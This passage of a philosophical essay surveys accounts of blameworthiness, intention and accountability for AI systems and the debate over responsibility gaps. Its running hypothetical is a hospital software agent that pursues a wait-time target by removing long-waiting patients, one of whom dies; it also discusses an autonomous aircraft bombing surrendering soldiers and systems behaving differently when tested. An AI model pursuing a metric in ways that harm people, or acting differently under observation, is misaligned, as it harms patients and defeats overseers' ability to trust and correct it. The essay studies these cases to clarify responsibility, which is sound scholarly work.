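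Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed a similar problem. If every fisherman has good reason to believe that the others will overfish, each has very little blameworthiness when the fish run out. They suggested treating the fishermen as one agent, whose blameworthiness would be close to 1, but left open how to divide it among them. They were less troubled by cases in which an outcome was certain to happen anyway, because people can rarely be certain. But an assassin who thought there was a one per cent chance that the other would fail to kill the victim would still have a blameworthiness of only 0.01.

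Beckers proposed a definition that deals with the clerk's excuse. An agent whose action caused an outcome is responsible for it if the agent believed another action would have made the outcome less likely. Such an agent is also responsible if it believed another action would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause. Rejecting the batch would have kept the clerk from causing the death without making the death more likely, so the clerk is responsible.

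To get a degree of responsibility, Beckers multiplies the difference in the chance of causing the outcome by a weight, α, and adds the result to the other difference. He does not say how large α should be. Suppose the clerk knew what was in the batch, shared the agent's estimates and was certain that a colleague would otherwise approve it. The clerk could not change the chance of death but had a 0.08 chance of causing it, so their degree of responsibility is 0.08α.

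The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees considered only the chance of causing the outcome. Beckers objected with an example of a bomb wired to two switches. An assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his partner will turn on the first switch, which is enough to set off the bomb. He turns on the second, making the explosion certain. Because of the wiring, this reduces the chance that his own choice will be a cause of the explosion from 0.6 to 0.4. Braham and van Hees's view absurdly implies that he has done what he should to avoid responsibility.

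Beckers also criticized Halpern and Pearl's account of causation. In an example he took from other critics, a gang leader orders his gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at the same time. On Halpern and Pearl's account, only the leader's action is a cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could easily accept this criticism because they allowed for using a different account of causation. The problem of the two assassins is more serious for them because it comes from their own definition of blameworthiness.

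Ward and colleagues found a different fault, in the rule that an agent intends only the possible outcome it most prefers. Suppose an app recommends addictive videos to keep someone watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the outcome the app most prefers. Under the rule, the app intends only the "watching" that happens while the user is asleep, which it cannot influence. The rule therefore implies that the app does not intend the ordinary watching, even though it chose the videos to produce it.

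Under Ward and colleagues' own definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she would not bother, so she intends them to grow. The full definition applies to particular circumstances, so the app can intend the user to watch while awake without intending anything about the user's sleep. They also proved that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome, in this sense, only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

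### Testing trained systems

We rarely know what a trained system prefers or how it represents the world, so Ward and colleagues also proposed a test based on behaviour. Researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system then acts differently. If so, this is evidence that it was acting to bring the outcome about. Ward and colleagues proved that the test agrees with their main definition if the system always responds to changes in the best possible way and acts differently only when it gains by doing so.

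They first applied it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then put the coin in front of the agent, the agent ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. The test indicates that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent's behaviour, although it had seemed to be going for the coin during training. Another agent, trained with coins in different places, did not head for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin.

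Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended aspirin unless they were allergic to it. The researchers took this change as evidence that the model had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

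In another conversation, researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It asked the user to guess a long yellow fruit. GPT-4 stopped trying if the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple. The researchers then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 tried to get the user to say "monkey" first, then "banana". By this test, it intended the user to say "monkey" as a means of getting them to say "banana".

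One result was much harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once the user already knew. Ward and colleagues suggested that it might not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the mention of C-4 might have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

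These demonstrations used a few prompts, so they do not show how consistently GPT-4 behaved. The test is also easy to pass. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accepted that their behavioural definition could cover a very broad range of systems, and thought it more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble a rational agent. Dennett would probably accept that, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks intentions require more than useful patterns of behaviour.

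The hospital could run the same kind of test on a copy of the waiting-list agent. If the copy stopped removing patients when the average was sure to fall anyway, this would be evidence about the agent's purpose that the log does not contain. But the investigators would have to test carefully for an intention to cause death. If they told the copy that the patient was certain to die that afternoon, it might leave the patient on the list only because the hospital takes dead patients off anyway. The investigators could then wrongly conclude that it had wanted the patient dead.

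In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposed a method for investigating intention after an autonomous system has caused unintended harm. The method measures agency and an "intention quotient", and generates counterfactual versions of the event as additional evidence. This is closer to what an inquiry would need, because it starts from a record of what the system did.

### A score for the whole system

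Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, proposed scoring a system as a whole instead of asking what it intended on one occasion. They use "intentionality" for behaviour that resembles purposeful action, so the word is closer to "intention" here than to "aboutness". Their Functional Intentionality Test gives a system 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions:

- **Purpose:** it pursues a stable objective.
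- **Foresight:** it anticipates the consequences of what it does.
- **Volition:** it starts actions that nobody prompted.
- **Temporal commitment:** it persists over time and through interruptions.
- **Coherence:** its steps fit together and serve its ends.

The final score is the average of the five. A score below 1 puts the system at level 0, and levels 1 to 4 begin at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari gave a score of about 3.0, or level 3, to an imaginary system that drafts contracts with little supervision. They recommended safeguards such as having a lawyer approve important clauses. They want people to supervise a system more closely as its score rises.

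The average can hide the dimension that matters most. If the waiting-list agent scored 4 each for purpose, temporal commitment and coherence, 3 for volition and 0 for foresight, its average would be 3.0, the same as a system that scored 3 on every dimension. But an agent that relentlessly pursues its target without foreseeing the effects on patients needs different safeguards from one that foresees them. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend looking at the separate scores when choosing safeguards, which seems more useful than relying on the average.

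They describe the test as "a measurement proposal, not a validated benchmark". Researchers do not yet know whether different people would score the same system similarly, and the boundaries between levels are provisional. Systems might also behave differently during the test than they do in use. Even a reliable score would not settle whether the agent intended the patient's death, because the score describes what the agent is generally like rather than what it intended in a particular case.

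### Do the formulas measure moral responsibility?

The formal definitions assume a kind of control that, according to Porter and colleagues, AI systems lack. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set free will aside and assume that agents always have choices. For Beckers, an AI system controls whatever it does if its program is running correctly. By that standard, a working cash machine controls how much money it pays out.

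The numbers also leave out much of what people care about when they blame one another. Two hospital managers might each remove the patient, with the same estimates and costs as the software agent, one reluctantly and the other without caring whether the patient lives. The formula makes both as blameworthy as the software. On Strawson's account, people would resent the second manager's indifference. The formula also leaves out how bad the outcome is, so before any discount for cost, a 0.08 increase in someone's chance of receiving a letter late gets the same number as a 0.08 increase in their chance of dying.

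Beckers avoids part of this criticism by separating responsibility from blame. He thinks an agent must be responsible for an outcome to be blameworthy for it, but that a definition of blame would also have to include how good or bad the outcome was, the downsides of the alternatives, and possibly what the agent intended.

The critics are right that these numbers do not measure moral responsibility as a whole, but they can still be useful. We can calculate them for the clerk and the managers, whom almost everyone accepts as moral agents. If a manager believed that leaving the software unsupervised would raise a patient's chance of dying by 0.08, that belief is relevant to whether the manager deserves blame, though other things are too. Engineers could also design an agent to avoid actions with high blameworthiness without deciding whether the agent could ever deserve blame.

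A calculation can also show two people where they disagree. The family's lawyer and the vendor's might accept the same formula but dispute the estimate of 0.10, the value of N or the list of alternatives. The formula will not settle these disputes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admitted that real agents do not have complete sets of probabilities and preferences, and that people would disagree about which ones a reasonable person should have.

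They also conceded that what they called "blameworthy" might be closer to what others call "responsible", and remarked that English uses a few words for many closely related notions. The formal literature has the same problem. In the 11–0 election, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives a voter who was certain that everyone else would vote for Mr B a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If Mr B's victory was a bad outcome, the voter's blameworthiness on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is 0, because Mr B would have won anyway. On Beckers's definition, the voter's degree of responsibility is α, because the vote helped to cause the victory and a vote against Mr B would not have. All three answers can be correct, because each formula measures something different about the vote.

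## Can a machine be accountable without being responsible?

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argued that a machine can be accountable without being responsible. In their view, a machine is accountable for a harm if it is an agent and the source of the harm, but to be responsible it would also need the right mental states. Many other philosophers think that nothing can be accountable unless it can deserve blame. The two sides partly mean different things by "accountable", but they also disagree about what machines lack.

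### Agents and levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders started from the idea that a description depends on which features the describer considers. They called a chosen set of observable features a level of abstraction. Suppose we overhear three people talking about something. Anne, who might buy it, mentions that it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who likes repairing things, notices that the engine is not the original. Carole, an economist, says that spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car, and they don't contradict one another, because each is interested in different features.

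Whether something is an agent also depends on the level. If we observe only that a thing affects its surroundings, a person and an earthquake are both agents. Floridi and Sanders thought this let in too much, so they chose a level with three further conditions:

- **Interactivity:** the agent and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the agent can change its own state without anything outside directly causing the change.
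- **Adaptability:** the agent's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn from experience.

One of their examples was Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it might face, containing coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. For each move, the operator draws a bead at random from the right box. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead for each move it made. If it draws or wins, the operator adds beads for those moves, which makes them more likely next time. After enough games, it never loses.

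An observer can see Menace learn over a whole tournament, but not in a single game. At the tournament level, it meets all three conditions for being an agent. But an observer who can also see the beads and the instructions will notice that the rules never change. The operator always draws at random from the right box, and only the number of beads changes. At this level Menace is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

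### From agents to moral agents

Floridi and Sanders counted an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagined two hospital agents, H and W, who each monitor a patient, make decisions and revise their methods based on past successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her. One agent is human and the other is artificial, but an observer who sees only how they interact, decide and adapt cannot tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders concluded that both are moral agents.

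They used a threshold to judge whether such an agent is good or bad. For a program that filters email, this could be the highest percentage of wrongly sorted messages that people will accept. For the waiting-list agent, it could be the number of patients needing surgery that it removes from the list. If the hospital tolerates no such removals, the agent became bad when it removed the patient who died, but if the hospital tolerates one a year, the agent may still count as good. The calculation is exact, but people have to choose the threshold, and most of the ethical judgement goes into that choice.

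On this account, an agent is accountable for something good or evil if the agent is its source. Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, was accountable for what he did but not responsible for it. Accountability in this sense is close to Hart's causal responsibility, except that it applies only to agents and not to things like storms.

Floridi and Sanders considered several objections. One was that machines have no goals. They replied that many programs pursue goals, so adding goals to the list of conditions would not separate H from W. Another was that machines have no mental states. They replied that an observer cannot directly observe anyone's mental states, and that such states matter only when we go on to ask whether the agent is responsible.

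Their answer about freedom was weaker. They argued that an adaptable machine is free in the relevant sense because it could have acted differently if it had chosen differently. This is the old compatibilist reply, which has trouble accounting for overwhelming compulsions.

The objection they took most seriously was that a machine cannot be a moral agent because nobody can sensibly hold it responsible. They agreed that blaming software would be ridiculous, but thought moral assessment involved more than blame. Parents correct small children who are not yet responsible for what they do, and people credit a search-and-rescue dog with saving a life although the dog thinks it is playing a game. Similarly, people can identify a program as the source of an evil and repair, isolate or delete it without punishing it.

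The examples show that people can give something credit without holding it responsible, but they are weaker evidence that the dog is a moral agent. The owner may praise the dog to train it, and the person it rescued may simply be grateful to be alive.

### Who chooses the level?

Menace is an agent only to people who cannot see how it works. Floridi and Sanders accepted the same result for commercial software, whose users usually cannot read the code, and thought a level of abstraction that hides the code was right for such products. So if a vendor published its code, its product could stop being an agent without any change in what it does.

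The hospital might regard the waiting-list system as an agent because its staff saw it find a new way to lower the average, while the vendor might not, because its engineers know that it follows a fixed rule of trying changes and keeping the ones that work. An inquiry would have to decide whose description to use. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, drew a similar contrast between the user's view and the designer's view. They imagined an agent controlled by a table. If the agent cannot modify the table, the designer can see that it is not a moral agent and is fully responsible for its behaviour. They argued that the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even if the agent can rewrite the entire table and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

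That conclusion limits what a vendor could gain from calling its product accountable, but it doesn't refute Floridi and Sanders, because a program could be accountable in their sense while its designer is responsible. Other critics have attacked their method, some arguing that no level of abstraction is the natural one for morality and that the level Floridi and Sanders chose is too simple. Floridi and Sanders could reply that the choice isn't arbitrary, because people can compare levels by how well they serve a purpose.

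The earthquake is a bigger problem for them. They rejected the simplest level because it would have made an earthquake an agent, so they relied on an opinion about what agents are when they chose the level. Someone who is just as sure that an email filter is not a moral agent can reject their level for the same reason. The story of H and W does not help either, because a level that leaves out every difference between a person and a machine will make them look alike.

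### Himma's standard account

Kenneth Einar Himma defined the terms more traditionally. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (Himma, 2009), he examined whether a moral agent has to be conscious. He defined an agent as something that can perform acts, which requires it to have the right kind of mental states. People and dogs are agents, but a tree isn't, because growing leaves is not an act in this sense. A moral agent is an agent that is accountable for its behaviour under moral standards, and Himma treated "accountable" and "morally responsible" as synonyms.

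Himma argued that something is a moral agent if it can choose its acts freely and knows right from wrong. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man does not freely choose what he does next. Himma broke knowledge of right and wrong down into several abilities. A moral agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and grasp basic principles, such as the one against intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must also recognise which facts make a principle relevant and apply the principle correctly in obvious cases, such as setting fire to someone.

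Neither capacity is defined in terms of consciousness, but Himma thought both presuppose it. He also argued that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame. His case now depends more on this second argument, because a current language model can explain why it is wrong to set fire to someone and can usually pick out the morally relevant facts in a story. A purely behavioural test of those abilities would therefore no longer exclude machines. Himma could insist that explaining a principle is different from understanding it, but he would then need to say what understanding adds.

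His definition is fairly typical. Brey (2014) found that definitions of "moral agent" tend to describe something that can reason about right and wrong, is expected to meet moral standards, and is responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences. Under such a definition, "a moral agent that is never responsible for anything" is close to a contradiction.

### The opposite uses of "accountable"

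Floridi and Sanders require less of an agent for accountability than for responsibility. For Watson and Shoemaker, accountability is an especially demanding kind of responsibility, the kind that makes sanctions or anger fair. Political scientists and software engineers use the word in other senses, so "the waiting-list agent is accountable" is true on some definitions and false on others.

| Definition | What being accountable requires | Is the waiting-list agent accountable? |
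|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Being an agent and the source of something good or evil | Yes, at a level where it counts as an agent |
| Watson | Being someone on whom it is fair to impose sanctions | No |
| Shoemaker | Being capable of regard for others, including empathy | No, unless it has empathy |
| Himma | Being a free agent that knows right from wrong | No, if this requires consciousness |
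| Bovens | Having to explain oneself to a forum that can impose consequences | No |
| ISO 25010 | Keeping records that trace actions to whoever performed them | Yes, if the log is part of the product |

The definitions also differ on which combinations are possible. Floridi and Sanders can say that Oedipus was accountable but not responsible. Watson cannot, because accountability in his sense is one of two kinds of responsibility. He can say that someone is responsible but not accountable for a cowardly act, if the act is attributable to them but it would be unfair to sanction them for it. Floridi and Sanders have to deny that this is possible, because on their definitions an agent must be the source of an action, and so accountable for it, to be responsible for it.

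Suppose the hospital's director tells an inquiry that the software is accountable for the patient's death. A follower of Floridi and Sanders would take this to mean that the harm came from the software and that somebody should repair it or turn it off. The patient's family could easily take it to mean that the hospital wants them to blame a computer.

This part of the disagreement is about words. Floridi and Sanders agree with Himma that it makes no sense to blame today's software, and neither side denies that software can cause deaths. If they said "source of the harm" and "fit for blame" instead of "accountable", they would have little left to argue about in the waiting-list case.

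In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) rejects the split between accountability and responsibility because she thinks that identifying a moral agent already means identifying a proper target of praise or blame. As an argument against Floridi and Sanders, this mostly restates the standard definition. Her practical objection is stronger. If people call software a moral agent, those who designed and commissioned it may escape blame and become more reckless. Floridi and Sanders expected the same change in vocabulary to help, because people would be less inclined to insist on finding a human to blame. These are opposite predictions about how people will behave, and no definition can settle which is right.

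### Apparent intentions and a duty of care

Some other disagreements are about what a machine would need before anyone could fairly treat it as a moral agent. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, built on Floridi and Sanders's view but set a higher standard with three requirements. The robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. People must be unable to explain its behaviour without ascribing to it a predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm. It must also behave in a way that makes sense only if it has a responsibility to some other moral agent.

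Sullins used "autonomy", "intentionality" and "responsibility" in modest senses. He called a machine autonomous, as engineers do, if nobody else is directly controlling it, which rules out remotely operated drones. Its intentions and beliefs can be merely apparent, much as in Dennett's view of the chess program. "Responsibility" here is mostly Hart's role responsibility, since Sullins's example is a robot nurse whose behaviour people can understand only by supposing that it believes it has a duty to care for its patients. He thought that such a robot would be a moral agent even if it were not conscious, and that no existing machine came close.

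The waiting-list agent fails at least two of these requirements. We can explain the removal by its target and some arithmetic, without supposing that it wants to do good or harm. It also shows no sign of believing that it has duties to patients. This second failure points to a weakness in Sullins's account. We can usually explain a thoroughly negligent nurse's behaviour without supposing that he believes in a duty to his patients, yet he is still a moral agent, though a bad one. If we require a machine to behave as if it had duties, we may recognise virtuous machines but miss wicked ones.

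The roboticist Ronald Arkin complained that Sullins's view made it needlessly complicated to assign responsibility for immoral actions. Sullins recommended treating machines without full moral agency like guard dogs, so that most of the blame for what they do goes to the people who own and operate them.

### Freedom and the landmine

Deborah Johnson (2006) agreed that computers matter morally but denied that they could ever be moral agents by themselves. In *Computer systems*, she took five conditions for action from the philosophical tradition. The agent must have an internal mental state, it must do something outwardly, the state must cause the behaviour, the behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must be on someone who can be helped or harmed. She thought computers could meet the last four conditions but not the first, because the mental state has to include an "intending to act",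 which comes from the agent's freedom.

Johnson explained this with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Each believes she is about to do something terrible, wants to stop her and sees a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack doesn't. In Johnson's view, each man made a free choice, and that is why John formed an intending to act and Jack did not. She admitted that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. When people pointed out that some computers are not deterministic either, she replied that we have no way of knowing whether they are free in the way humans are.

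This reply supports a weaker conclusion than Johnson's. If we cannot know whether a computer's freedom could be like ours, we should be unsure whether computers could be moral agents, but Johnson concluded that they never can be. Sullins described a similar argument by Selmer Bringsjord about a robot called PERI, which could hold on to a globe or drop it. Its program determined which it did, and adding a random element would not have made the choice any more the robot's own. Sullins answered that upbringing and brain chemistry shape people's choices in much the same way, so requiring complete independence would rule out humans as moral agents too.

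Johnson's more lasting contribution was her claim that computers are "moral entities". Suppose a child steps on a landmine many years after a battle and dies. Nobody designed or placed the mine in order to kill that child. But people had set it up to respond to pressure, so its explosion was unlike the fall of a rock. Johnson said that the mine has "intentionality", meaning that a designer has prepared it to behave in certain ways when it receives certain inputs. Her use of the word differs from both aboutness and intention in the usual sense.

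Johnson therefore thought we should evaluate the designer, the artefact and the user together. She said the same about a program that teaches itself to break into computers, because people who release something whose behaviour they cannot predict are taking a risk. For the same reason, she objected to levels of abstraction that show only the machine and leave out the people who made and used it. In the waiting-list case, she would want the inquiry to examine the vendor's design, the target the hospital chose and how the software pursued it. She would reject any description of the removal as something the software did alone.

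### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

Véliz's main argument is about sentience, by which she meant at least the ability to feel pleasure and pain. She imagined moral zombies, creatures that act exactly as human moral agents do but feel nothing. A moral zombie could give money to charity or betray a friend, but it would not be glad to have saved a life or feel guilty about taking one. She argued that such creatures could do good and harm, as hurricanes can, but could not be moral agents, and that algorithms are similar to them.

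Véliz argued that a moral agent must be able to govern itself and respond to reasons. If a robot offered to carry someone's heavy shopping, she argued, the person's aching arms would not be a reason for the robot, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like and doesn't care. It would only be following an instruction. In her view, an agent doesn't need to have felt every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but it must have felt some. She concluded that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are one kind, because nothing could recognise ethical problems and respond to them properly without being able to feel.

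Véliz also offered evidence from behaviour. Software that recruits students for expensive, low-quality colleges looks for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The software doesn't consider whether this is right, and it can't resign. She wrote that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons.

That was a reasonable description of most software in 2021, but it does not fit language models well. People now routinely change what a model does by explaining something in ordinary English. A model can also refuse a task, as GPT-4 did in one of Ward and colleagues' tests. If a doctor told a waiting-list agent built on a language model that a patient would die without surgery, the agent might well put the patient back on the list. Véliz can still say that the doctor's message was only an input and that the patient's life did not matter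 to the agent. But her case then depends almost entirely on the agent's lack of feeling, and the recruiting software's inability to resign adds little to it.

She used psychopaths to argue that intelligence does not guarantee moral agency. They can be very intelligent and discuss moral arguments, but they lack remorse and sympathy. This is good evidence against the idea that a clever enough machine would be a moral agent. It is not evidence that moral agency requires sentience, because psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain. It suggests that a moral agent needs to care about others, but something might care, in the sense of giving other people's interests weight in all its decisions, without feeling anything.

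Semler (2025) argued that something could have the core capacities for moral agency without being conscious. Semler disagrees with Himma and Véliz about what moral agency depends on, and agreeing on a vocabulary could not resolve that disagreement. Semler's view doesn't imply that any existing machine is a moral agent. Some philosophers who allow for a limited moral agency without consciousness think that current AI systems are not even genuine agents, because these systems work towards objectives that people have given them and cannot reflect critically on their own values.

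A further doubt concerns where a machine's values come from. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) argues that even a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs would not be responsible, because its history would deprive it of autonomy. Claude is an obvious case, since Anthropic chose the principles and trained the model on them in an attempt to make it a virtuous agent. Sullins would point out that parents also try to make their children virtuous. Perhaps the difference is that children can come to question what their parents taught them, and many do. If so, the objection to the machine is that it cannot revise its values for itself, which a later machine might be able to do.

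### Language-model agents and partial responsibility

Floridi and Sanders's conditions give an ambiguous result for software agents built on language models. Such an agent is interactive, and if it works overnight without instructions, it seems autonomous too. It may also keep notes on what worked and behave differently the next day, so its users will see it adapt. But if nobody retrains the underlying model, an engineer can describe the same agent as a fixed function that receives different text each day because its notes have changed. The notes play the same role as the beads in Menace's 300 matchboxes. The definition is consistent in classifying both machines the same way, but it is unlikely to satisfy readers who want to know what is special about the newer, far more complex one.

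The philosopher Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that people can hold machines responsible in some ways and not in others. Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility suggest how this might work for the waiting-list agent. If a character is just a stable pattern of behaviour, the removal could be attributable to the agent, and the staff might fairly call it ruthless, but "ruthless" is only a figure of speech if having a character requires the agent to care about things.

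Answerability is more promising for a language model, because the staff can ask it why it removed the patient and criticise its reply. But as Brophy warned, the reply may not describe what produced the decision. The staff could still tell the agent that its reason was bad and check whether it stopped removing patients, which would hold it answerable in a limited way. The agent, as the case describes it, does not seem able to be accountable in Shoemaker's sense, because people who are angry at a wrongdoer want that person to appreciate what they have done to someone.

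Behdadi and Munthe found the debate conceptually confused and of little practical use because it was stuck between standard views, like Himma's, and views based only on how a machine functions, like Floridi and Sanders's. They proposed asking instead how far people should include machines in practices whose participants are normally assumed to be responsible moral agents. A hospital could decide whether software may take patients off a list without first deciding whether the software is a moral agent. That question would be harder to avoid if someone proposed to punish the software by switching it off, because this would be a punishment only if the software could mind being switched off.

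## Who answers for a harm that no person intended?

Philosophers disagree about whether someone must be to blame when a machine causes a harm that nobody intended. Some think there can be a responsibility gap, in which the people who built and used the machine had too little control over it to deserve blame, and the machine cannot deserve blame either. Courts can often decide who must pay without settling this question, because many legal rules do not require intent and some do not require fault.

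### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) started from the usual way of dividing responsibility between a machine's maker and its user. Users learn from the operating manual what the machine will do, which gives them control over it. With simple things like candles, people already know what to expect. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

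Matthias thought this arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after its maker has sold it. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office building adjust to passengers' movements to keep waits short. One day a lift leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own settings and that nobody could have predicted what it would do that day. The manufacturer also can't remove all the errors, because the system learns by trial and error.

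In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would take too many resources. Who should be put on trial? The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they also cannot predict or control its choices. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer took a risk by sending the weapon, much as an officer does when firing artillery that may miss. But Sparrow thought that once a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer would be blamed for decisions he or she did not control.

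The remaining candidate is the machine, but Sparrow argued that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires suffering. Destroying an aircraft that could not suffer would not punish it. If it could suffer as people do, we would have to care about its death as we care about a soldier's, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare us such a loss.

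Together, the two papers give the following argument:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things that autonomous machines do.
3. The machines are not responsible for these things either.
4. Therefore, when these things cause harm, nobody is responsible.

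The third premise is mainly Sparrow's, since Matthias was interested only in the people. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines, so morality and the law would have to adapt. Sparrow instead concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a war cannot be just unless someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

### What "responsible" means in each premise

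The first premise is most plausible if "responsible" means open to blame. Matthias mentioned two senses of the word. In the first, a responsible person should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs. In the second, they are a proper target of the attitudes Strawson described, such as resentment. The first sense is close to answerability, which requires much less control than blame does. The lift's manufacturer can explain why it sold a system that learns by making mistakes, and people can judge that explanation, even though nobody could have predicted the wait on the 34th floor.

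Matthias also treated moral and legal responsibility together, and concluded that manufacturers could be neither morally responsible nor liable. But the argument rests on a premise about blame, and a manufacturer can be liable without being to blame. In many countries, a company may have to pay for the harm a defective product causes even if it took all reasonable care. This is one form of what Hart called liability responsibility.

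Whether the second premise, about control, is true depends on how precisely someone has to foresee a harm. Matthias emphasised that the manufacturer could not predict what the lift would do in a given situation. But we blame a man who throws bricks off a roof even though he cannot tell whom he will hit. Similarly, the vendor could not have known that its waiting-list agent would remove this particular patient, but it could have worked out that dropping people who have waited a long time lowers the average wait.

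Sparrow expressly meant moral and legal responsibility in his third premise. He agreed that a machine can cause deaths. Floridi and Sanders could therefore accept the premise and still call the machine accountable in their sense.

Sparrow also relied on the principle that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously. His own comparison with child soldiers makes this hard to believe. Child soldiers make their own decisions but are too young to deserve punishment, and Sparrow thought that their commanders' lack of control over them made it difficult to say who was responsible for their killings. Most people would blame a commander who gave a rifle to a nine-year-old all the more because nobody could control what the child did with it. International criminal law makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15. The commander may not be to blame for each death as he would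 be if he had ordered it, but he is to blame for creating the danger.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people have been discussing several problems under one name. They distinguish four:

- **Culpability gap:** something goes wrong, but everyone involved has a good excuse. For example, a car crashes while driving itself, and neither the driver nor any of the companies behind it could have predicted or prevented the crash.
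- **Moral accountability gap:** people cannot explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
- **Public accountability gap:** officials cannot explain their decisions to the public. This can happen when a welfare agency uses software from a private contractor that will not disclose how it works.
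- **Active responsibility gap:** people who make or use a system do not recognise their duties to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out. A manager may sincerely believe that her product benefits everyone and that its bad effects are not her concern.

Matthias's argument concerns only the first gap. The second is close to a gap in answerability, and the third uses Bovens's definition of accountability. The fourth is about future tasks, so it can exist before anyone is harmed. None of them strictly requires a machine that learns, since a large bureaucracy can also produce a disaster for which everyone has an excuse.

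A remedy for one gap may do little for another. If engineers worked out after the patient's death exactly how the waiting-list agent came to remove the patient, the hospital could give the family a better explanation, but this would not show that anyone could have foreseen the removal. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a military commander who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for the civilians it kills, even if nobody can explain why it targeted them.

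They recommend meaningful human control, an approach Santoni de Sio had developed with Jeroen van den Hoven. It has two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires the people and machines, taken together, to respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who understands what the system can and cannot do, and who knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour.

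The waiting-list arrangement fails the first condition, because a patient's need for surgery did nothing to keep them on the list. It may well fail the second too, because the clerk who could stop a removal perhaps did not understand the agent, and the vendor's engineers, who did understand it, perhaps never thought of themselves as responsible for patients. The hospital could put a properly trained doctor in charge of removals. This would also give the hospital someone to blame, but the blame would be fair only if the doctor had enough time and authority to do the job.

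### Do the gaps exist, and do they matter?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that technology creates a gap, describing moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that people can extend to new kinds of machine. This is a better reply about answerability than about punishment, since no amount of flexibility will enable a machine to suffer. Kiener (2024) also rejects the idea of a gap, but argues that too many people are responsible. If the manager, the vendor and the clerk share responsibility for the patient's death, the difficulty is deciding what to demand of each.

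Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accepted in 2016 that some harms would be nobody's fault, but compared them to the collapse of a bridge whose engineers had taken every reasonable precaution. They thought that having nobody to blame was no moral problem if people had made the technology as safe as they feasibly could and it reduced the risks both overall and for each person involved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care in building AI, even if it may be clear for bridges. They also worry about letting engineers decide what is enough, since engineers may honestly believe they did enough when the public would disagree.

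Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist but complains that nobody has explained clearly when they occur. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted its exact behaviour, but this does not excuse her, because she should have taken more care. Nor does it excuse someone who knows that the risk is high, or who wants the vehicle to hurt people. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone has been careful and well-meaning.

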